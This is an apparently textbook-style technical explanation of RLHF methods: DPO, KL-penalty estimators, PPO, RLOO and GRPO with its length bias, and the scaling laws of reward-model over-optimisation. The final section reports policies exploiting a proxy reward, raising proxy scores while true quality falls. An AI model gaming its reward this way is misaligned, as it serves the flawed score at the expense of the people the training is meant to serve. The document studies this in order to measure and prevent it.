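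The result also describes the end point of training, which a real run may never reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) presents the result as only suggestive of what happens in practice, partly because an explicit penalty often does little more than stopping training early, which the proof doesn't appear to cover.

### From the best policy to DPO

The formula for $\pi^*$ turns a reward into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

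$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The only part of this reward that we can't compute from the two models' probabilities is $\beta \log Z(x)$, but it depends on the prompt alone. It is one of the per-prompt constants that comparisons leave open, and it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt:

$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

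In the example at β = 1, C's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.529, and B's falls from 0.3 to 0.292. The two terms are 0.973 for C and −0.027 for B. Their difference is 1, which is how much higher C's original score is than B's.

To turn this into a loss for a policy with parameters θ, let $s_\theta$ be the reward that the policy implies, leaving out the constant:

$$s_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

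DPO puts these implied rewards into the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Classical RLHF fits a reward to people's choices and then searches for the best policy. DPO fits the policy directly to those choices, so it needs no separate reward model, though it still needs the frozen reference policy. During training, it computes the probabilities of answers already in the dataset instead of generating new ones.

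At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the implied rewards for both answers in a pair are zero and the predicted probability of every human choice is 0.5. Each training step then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the implied rewards rank wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the policy could degenerate.

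"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Since the two methods have the same objective, PPO must have fallen short of the best policy. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In direct comparisons, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time.

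DPO and PPO can produce different results from limited data, even though they share an objective. DPO's loss covers only the answers in its dataset, while PPO keeps sampling and scoring new answers from the current policy. The penalty's protection also weakens in DPO when people all prefer the same answer. As with a reward model, the loss on a unanimous choice can always be lowered further, so training pushes the rejected answer's probability towards zero, however large β is.

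### Putting the penalty into training

Methods that sample from the policy have to estimate the penalty from those samples. InstructGPT's version of PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token. If the trained policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference policy gives it 0.6, the token's reward falls by β ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41β. These per-token penalties add up to the penalty on the whole completion in the one-step objective. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, instead adds an estimate of the divergence to the training loss as a separate term.

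The three common estimators all come from a blog post by John Schulman. The table applies them to the earlier yes-or-no example, in which training raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9. The last column shows how steeply each estimator's average rises with the probability of "yes" if software differentiates it as part of the loss.

| Estimator | Formula | If "yes" | If "no" | Average | Slope in the loss |
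|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 |
| K2 | $\frac{1}{2}\left(\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)^2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 2.20 |
| K3 | $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1 + \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 4.44 |
| True KL divergence | | | | 0.368 | 2.20 |

K1 and K3 both equal the true KL divergence on average. K3 is also never negative and usually varies less between samples, though not in this example, where the two policies are far apart. But differentiating either estimate gives the wrong gradient on average. Tang and Munos (2025) explain why in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each sample and how often each sample occurs. Software that differentiates the loss treats the samples as fixed, so it leaves out the second effect.

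For K1, the part that remains averages zero, so putting K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. Unlike K1, K2 has the wrong value but the right gradient, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also shows. K3 penalises the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which leads to a different best policy. At β = 1, the best policy's probabilities for A, B and C would be about 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57 instead of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

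Subtracting K1 from the reward avoids the problem, because the algorithm then treats the penalty like any other part of the reward and adjusts how often the policy produces each completion. Tang and Munos identify another fault in penalties differentiated one token at a time. An early token can lead to text to which the two models assign very different probabilities, and a separate loss for each token leaves out that effect.

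*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested the combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with an answer key.

| Estimator | Where it goes | Correct gradient? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

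Of the two stable versions, the one with K1 in the reward produced better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics and 19% higher on physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty, since the same β doesn't restrain the policy equally in both versions.

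The error matters less when the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics at β = 0.001 and found that using K3 in the loss gave nearly the same reward for a given divergence as using the correct gradient. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. These two models differed much more, and the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence while K3 made little progress.

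### Why reasoning recipes often weaken the penalty

Since 2025, many recipes for training reasoning models have used a very small β or dropped the penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes training with verifiable rewards as regularised too, but with "different best practices".

One of the two original reasons for the penalty largely disappears when an answer key replaces the reward model, because the key stays accurate however far the policy moves. The penalty also holds the policy back more on hard problems. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. At β = 1, the best policy solves it only 0.27% of the time, even after perfect training. At β = 0.1, it solves it about 96% of the time. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run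 the reference policy on every completion.

The experiments by Shah and colleagues are consistent with this reasoning: in both stable versions, lower values of β gave higher scores on mathematics. This counts against a stronger claim by Korbak and colleagues, who argued that RLHF succeeds because it stays near a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. However, the tests measured correctness, not the variety that Korbak and colleagues wanted to protect. The penalty makes the best policy preserve the reference policy's relative probabilities among the answers that pass, so without it the objective no longer favours keeping several correct solutions over repeating one.

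The penalty can still steady training in large asynchronous runs, where some machines generate completions while others update the policy, so the model learns from text written by slightly older versions. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training was unstable without a penalty, but stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss at β = 0.005. They also report that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty. If each reset replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one, the penalty limits how far the policy moves between resets, but not over the whole run.

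## How the one-step problem is trained

Developers can't compute the best policy directly, so they adjust the model's parameters θ gradually, using scored samples of its completions. Three common methods, PPO, RLOO and GRPO, differ mainly in what they compare each score with and how they divide credit among the tokens.

### The policy gradient

Only the policy's probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient of the one-step objective is

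$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_x \mathcal{D}(x) \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

To estimate the inner sum from samples, we need the probability of each completion as a weight. The derivative of a logarithm supplies it, since $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

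This is the policy gradient, which a program can estimate by sampling a completion and multiplying its score by the gradient of its log-probability. Williams published this method, called REINFORCE, in 1992. It needs the score's value but not its gradient, so the score can come from a test suite or a reward model. With a KL divergence penalty, $r(x, y)$ stands for the reward minus the completion's penalty.

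The log-probability of a completion is a sum over its tokens, so the update is too:

$$r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Each token's weight is the whole score. If a 200-token answer scores 3, each token has a weight of 3, not 3/200. The token-level view leads to the same result because, when the only reward comes at the end, the total future reward after any token is the whole score.

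Suppose the model has one logit for each of three completions, A, B and C. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. The gradient for each logit is the completion's probability times the difference between its score and the average score of 0.7. This gives −0.35 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.26 for C, so training shifts probability from A to the other two.

Estimates from single samples vary widely. Half the time, the program samples A, whose score is 0, and makes no change. When it samples C, its estimate for C's logit is 1.6, about six times the true value.

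### Baselines

A baseline $b$ reduces this noise. The program subtracts it from the score before multiplying, and the difference, $r(x, y) - b$, is the completion's advantage. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled completion. In that case it doesn't change the average update, because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

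In the example, a baseline of 0.7 lowers the standard deviation of the gradient estimate for C's logit from 0.68 to 0.40. The benefit is much larger if the scores are 100, 101 and 102. The true gradient is still 0.26, but the standard deviation is about 41 without a baseline and 0.40 with a baseline of 100.7.

Reward model scores have offsets that differ between prompts, because human comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. A simple baseline, the average of all rewards so far in training, can't remove these offsets.

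The one-step problem allows a better baseline, because a program can give the model the same prompt many times. The average score of the other completions estimates what the model usually earns on that prompt, and subtracting it cancels any constant added to all the scores. An agent learning CartPole can't easily make repeated attempts from the same state, because it may never again reach the same position and speed in the middle of an episode.

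### The advantages in a group of four

Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and only the first is right. With a verifiable reward, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts from each score the average of the other three. Another option is to subtract the average of the whole group, 0.25. GRPO does this, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, 0.433.

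| Answer | Reward | Average of the others | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (right) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Each of the other three (wrong) | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

RLOO leaves out a completion's own score because a baseline must not depend on the completion. Subtracting the average of all $G$ scores in the group breaks this rule, but it only scales the RLOO advantage by exactly $(G-1)/G$, as Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With four completions, as here, the factor is 3/4, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

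### PPO and its value network

PPO, the RL algorithm used to train InstructGPT, treats each token as an action. It extends the basic policy gradient with a value network and a limit on the size of updates.

PPO uses the value network's estimates of $V(s_t)$ to give each token its own advantage. With $\gamma$ = 1, the usual formula is

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

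The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is the change in estimated value it causes, plus any reward it receives directly. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, so the advantage is the final score minus $V(s_t)$.

In the soup example, with exact values and λ = 0, the advantages of "very" and "good" are their gains in expected score, 0.9 and 1. But if the network estimates the value after "very" as 2 instead of 3, the advantage of "very" becomes 2 − 2.1 = −0.1, and training discourages a good choice. At λ = 1, this error does no harm on average, because it shifts the advantages of "good" and "hot" by the same amount. However, the advantage of "very" is noisier, because it depends on which word follows. Low values of λ therefore reduce noise but introduce bias when the value network is wrong.

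The limit on updates is called clipping. Generating text is slow, so PPO can take several gradient steps on one batch of completions. After the first step, the completions come from a slightly older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's new probability to its old one, and maximises

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$$

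With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once it is 20% more likely than before, and one with a negative advantage stops once it is 20% less likely.

PPO uses a lot of memory because it can require four models to be loaded at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the value network is usually about as large as the policy. The value network is also hard to train to be accurate at every token, because the score arrives only at the last one.

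### RLOO and the case against PPO

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue in *Back to Basics* (2024) that PPO's additions to basic policy-gradient methods solve problems that rarely arise in RLHF. Noisy updates can ruin the policy of an agent that starts with random behaviour, but a pretrained language model's updates should be less noisy because it concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step.

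They tested this by removing parts of PPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell at each lower value, so accepting bias to reduce noise made the results worse. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and turning it off made little difference. When they also removed the ratio $\rho_t$, performance improved slightly.

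Their third argument concerns the token-level description. Only a finished completion receives a real score, so they treat the completion as a single action and train with RLOO. Kool, van Hoof and Welling had proposed the leave-one-out estimator in 2019, in a paper titled *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*

The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to the datasets' reference answers. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with λ = 1 and without clipping or the probability ratio.

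| Method | Action | Baseline | Reddit summaries (Pythia) | Conversations (Pythia) | Conversations (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 completions per prompt | Completion | Other completions | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 completions per prompt | Completion | Other completion | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | Completion | Average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | Value network | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
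| PPO | Token | Value network | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

REINFORCE and the vanilla policy gradient define an action differently, but their results are within 3 points of each other. We would expect a small difference because the two descriptions are equivalent. Sampling each prompt several times helped more. RLOO with four completions per prompt scored 6 to 9 points higher than REINFORCE, though generating the extra completions takes time.

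The comparison with PPO is less convincing. On the Llama conversations, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four completions. Such short answers suggest that the PPO run went wrong, so a better-tuned version might have done much better. The experiments still show that RLHF can work well without a value network.

### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped ratio for each token but replaces the value network with the average reward of a group of completions sampled for the same prompt. Every token in a completion receives the same advantage, so GRPO assigns credit as if the completion were one action, even though its formula is written token by token.

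The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. They made only one update per batch of answers, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. Apart from a constant factor and the placement of the KL penalty, this version of GRPO differs from RLOO only in dividing by the group's standard deviation and by each answer's length.

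The division by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update from a group with $k$ right answers out of $G$ is

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G - k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probabilities of the right answers, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the average for the wrong ones. The formula leaves out the division by length. In a group of 64, the multiplier is about 4 times as large when half the answers are right as when only one is. Without the division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$, and it is about 16 times as large.

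*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes this effect as giving very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the rare answers in a lopsided group, such as the single right answer with an advantage of 1.73. But the multiplier for the whole group is still largest for an even split, and the division only narrows the difference between even and lopsided groups.

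With large groups, the division makes training maximise $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$ on each prompt instead of the pass rate $p$. An increase in the pass rate from 5% to 6% then counts about 2.2 times as much as an increase from 50% to 51%. A developer might want this extra weight on hard problems, but very easy problems get it too.

When all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so no choice of divisor helps. Bay and Yearick calculate from recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that 44% of groups of eight answers would be entirely right or entirely wrong. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples replacements. Larger groups also help, particularly on hard prompts. The average update reaches 95% of its large-group size at 11 answers for a prompt with a 50% pass rate, and at 69 answers for a prompt with a 5% pass rate.

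### Equal credit for every token

RLOO and GRPO give every token in an answer the same advantage, including tokens that made the answer worse. The soup example shows why this isn't a mistake. With the average score of 2.1 as the baseline, both words in "very good" have an advantage of 1.9, and both words in "very hot" have an advantage of −0.1. Training on "very hot" therefore slightly discourages "very", although it was the better first word.

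However, "good" and "hot" are equally likely after "very", so the average advantage of "very" is (1.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.9. PPO with an exact value network gives it the same advantage. For the second word, the advantages are 1.9 and −0.1 instead of PPO's 1 and −1, but the difference between them is 2 in both cases, and only the difference affects the choice between the words. Equal weights therefore produce the right update on average, but they need more samples.

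The number of samples can matter a lot in a long answer, where one wrong step may spoil hundreds of good tokens. Assigning credit more finely requires extra information, such as a value network's estimates. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Each token's advantage was then the sum of the normalised scores from the end of its step onwards. This version of GRPO outperformed the version with a single score at the end.

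### The bias from dividing by length

GRPO's original formula averages over the tokens in each answer, which divides the answer's advantage by its length. The policy gradient doesn't include this division. If a group of four has one right answer and three equally rewarded wrong ones of 100, 200 and 400 tokens, each token in the longest wrong answer is penalized a quarter as much as each token in the shortest.

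| Answer | Tokens | GRPO advantage | Weight per token after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 1.73 | 0.0173 |
| Wrong | 100 | −0.58 | −0.0058 |
| Wrong | 200 | −0.58 | −0.0029 |
| Wrong | 400 | −0.58 | −0.0014 |

The longest wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty per token that the shortest gets. On average, training penalizes longer wrong answers as if they were smaller mistakes, so the policy can reduce its penalty by writing more when its answer will be wrong. Among right answers, dividing by length favours short ones.

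Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and also found it in PPO software. All five open-source programs they examined divided the loss by the length of the response, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

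Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of the length. They compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. At first, answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter, and the two methods had similar accuracy.

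DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, and the model's answers grew much longer during training. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may be part of the cause, though many researchers took the growth as a sign of better reasoning. The bias is unlikely to be the whole cause, because right answers grew as well as wrong ones. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, wrong answers averaged 1,039 characters for the base model and 8,206 for R1-Zero, while right answers averaged 621 and 4,965. The bias favours shorter right answers, so it can explain their growth only if the tendency to write long wrong answers carried over to right ones.

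DAPO instead divides once by the total number of tokens in the group, which is 800 in the example, as the formula in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) shows. Each token in the longest wrong answer then has the same weight as each token in the shortest, but tokens in groups with long answers still have less weight than tokens in groups with short ones. Some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, keeps GRPO's original divisions.

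### Is GRPO just filtered fine-tuning?

Critics have asked whether a method that treats the whole answer as one action should count as reinforcement learning. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that two assumptions in the usual token-level MDP together turn the problem into a contextual bandit and GRPO into a form of supervised fine-tuning. The assumptions are that a state is only the sequence of tokens so far, and that the reward comes at the end and training spreads it equally over all tokens.

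GRPO's formula becomes simpler if we drop the KL penalty and assume that clipping has no effect. All tokens in an answer have the same advantage, so it can be moved outside the sum over tokens. With right-or-wrong rewards, all right answers to a prompt share one positive advantage and all wrong answers share one negative advantage. Maximizing the remaining formula raises the log-probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones.

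The simplified method is called filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The model answers a batch of questions, a checker sorts the answers, and training raises or lowers their probabilities with equal weights. The model then answers the next batch. The table compares the method's test accuracy with GRPO's, in percent. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target.

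| Model and task | GRPO | Filtered fine-tuning on right and wrong answers | Filtered fine-tuning on right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 83.7 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.5 | not reported |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.24 | 76.37 | 74.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.43 | 65.89 | 53.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.73 | 37.86 | 44.01 |
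| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 55.96 | 54.91 | 56.92 |

Most of the scores in the first two columns are close. The GSM8K test has about 1,000 problems, so a score near 83% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between 82.4 and 83.7 could easily be chance. The 5.5-point gap for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown is less likely to be chance.

The DeepSeek-Math comparison is also weaker than it looks. Samineni and colleagues report 0.07% accuracy for the model before training, whereas *DeepSeekMath* reports 82.9% for the same model. A mismatch in the prompt or answer format could explain such a low score. If so, both methods may have done little more than restore an ability the model already had.

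The algebra is sound, but it doesn't show that GRPO isn't reinforcement learning. The simplified method gives right answers a weight of +1 and wrong answers −1. If the reward $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the weight is $2(r - 0.5)$, so apart from the division by length, this is REINFORCE with a constant baseline of 0.5. Discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong changes only how much each prompt counts. The experiments therefore compare two policy-gradient methods, and we should expect similar results.

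When the only reward comes at the end of an answer, the total reward still to come, called the "return-to-go", is the same for every token, so the policy gradient gives every token equal weight. Samineni and colleagues say that GRPO ignores the return-to-go, and they also blame equal credit for the growth in answer length, but the bias comes from dividing by length. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations, because GRPO and their simplified method both showed the length bias. Results from Dr. GRPO can, because it gives every token in an answer the same weight and still stopped the excessive growth.

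### What still separates it from ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains on a fixed set of good answers. Policy-gradient methods instead keep sampling answers from the current policy, and they can also learn from bad answers.

*DeepSeekMath* tested both differences on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers once from the starting model and trains on the correct ones, did worse than a version that kept sampling from the current policy. The gap opened late in training, when the policy had moved away from the starting model. GRPO did better still. But GRPO used graded scores from a reward model, while the fine-tuning methods used a simple correctness check, so its lead doesn't come only from training on wrong answers.

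Training on wrong answers doesn't always help. In the table above, adding them raised Countdown accuracy by 12 points for the larger Qwen model but lowered it by 6 for the smaller one. Training on wrong answers alone left both Qwen models at 0% on Countdown. Both models had solved almost none of these problems before training, and making a few wrong answers less likely gives little indication of where the right ones are. Ahmadian and colleagues got more consistent results with reward-model scores when they compared RLOO with RAFT, which trains only on the best of several fresh samples. With two samples per prompt, RLOO's win rate averaged 61.3% over the three settings, compared with 56.1% for RAFT. Random noise in the scores also hurt RAFT more, because RAFT relies on picking the best sample correctly.

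In the most careful test, *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on a synthetic counting task, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Fine-tuning used only the correct answers from 192 per prompt, all sampled from the base model at the start. Its settings were tuned over 27 runs, while GRPO used a single untuned recipe. With the same 73 prompts, GRPO scored 77.8% on the test and fine-tuning scored 66.9%, close to the base model's 67.3%. On two other sets of prompts, where both methods sampled the same number of answers, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points.

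Chaudhry then drew new samples from the updated model twice during fine-tuning, which recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. GRPO drew new samples at each of its 300 steps, so sampling more often during fine-tuning might close more of the gap. The fine-tuning used only right answers, so the experiment doesn't test Samineni and colleagues' version, which also uses wrong ones. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of task.

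Samineni and colleagues suggest that exact advantages aren't essential, citing findings that random rewards can improve Qwen models. When Chaudhry gave GRPO random rewards as a control, accuracy fell to 47.7%, though this was a single run.

The evidence is stronger for another of Samineni and colleagues' conclusions, that this kind of training mainly refines abilities the model already has. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, Chaudhry's base model solved 98% of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. GRPO did improve reliability. With random sampling, 42.5% of the base model's answers were right, compared with 70% to 77% of the GRPO models' answers. *DeepSeekMath* similarly reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer right more often but didn't increase the share of problems it could solve at least once in many attempts.

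## How far a reward model can be optimised before quality falls

PPO, RLOO and GRPO all push a policy towards completions that score well, even if the scores are wrong. In the example with completions A, B and C, weakening the KL penalty kept raising the proxy reward, while the gold reward peaked and then fell. Researchers call optimisation past this peak over-optimisation. Experiments since 2022 have found it in real language models and measured how the peak depends on the reward model, its training data and the optimisation method.

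### Measuring optimisation pressure

Researchers usually measure optimisation pressure by the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the reference policy. They estimate this divergence from samples after reinforcement learning, and calculate it with a formula for best-of-n sampling.

Best-of-n leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but keeping only the highest-scoring of *n* completions gives each prompt a new distribution over completions, so we can treat it as a policy. To find its divergence, rank all possible completions by score, and let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's probability that lies at or below a given completion. For a single draw, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. All *n* draws lie below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the highest of them has density $n u^{n-1}$. This density is also the ratio of the completion's probability under best-of-n to its probability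 under the reference policy, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.4 nats for *n* = 10, 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for *n* = 60,000. Once *n* is large, doubling the number of samples adds about 0.69 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two completions tie and that each one has a tiny probability. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely completions, one of which scores higher. However large *n* is, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In general, it can't exceed ln(1/ε), where ε is the reference policy's probability of the top-scoring completion.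 For C, which has a reference probability of 0.2, the limit is 1.61 nats.

The formula is accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely completion is far below 1. If no completion has a probability above $7 \times 10^{-10}$, the error at *n* = 1,000 is less than 0.002 nats. Long answers can meet this condition, but one-word answers usually don't.

Many results are simpler in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Shifting the whole distribution upwards raises the average score by $m$ with the smallest possible divergence, $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats. The largest gain for a given divergence is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$, which is proportional to $d$, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

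### A reward model in place of human judges

Finding out when quality falls requires measuring it many times, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of completions, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

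They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty. To make the scores comparable, the researchers shifted them so that the initial policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

The table shows answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" that best-of-n selected using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

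| *n* | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as *n* grows, because adding samples cannot lower the maximum. The gold score goes up and down on a single question, and only the average over many questions gives a smooth curve. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as rating the pothole above the sponge.

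### The two laws and their peaks

Averaged over prompts, the gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula to each. With the coefficients renamed $a$ and $b$, the formulas are

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

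For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, so the gold reward peaks at a distance of $d = a/2b$, where it equals $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b \log d - b$, so the gold reward peaks when $\log d = a/b - 1$, where it equals $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$.

The last four rows of the table use made-up coefficients.

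| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |
| Example coefficients | *a* = 1, *b* = 0.2 | *a* = 1, *b* = 0.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20.1 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 25 nats | 148 nats |

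In the example, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples and falls back to its starting level when the divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4, whatever the coefficients.

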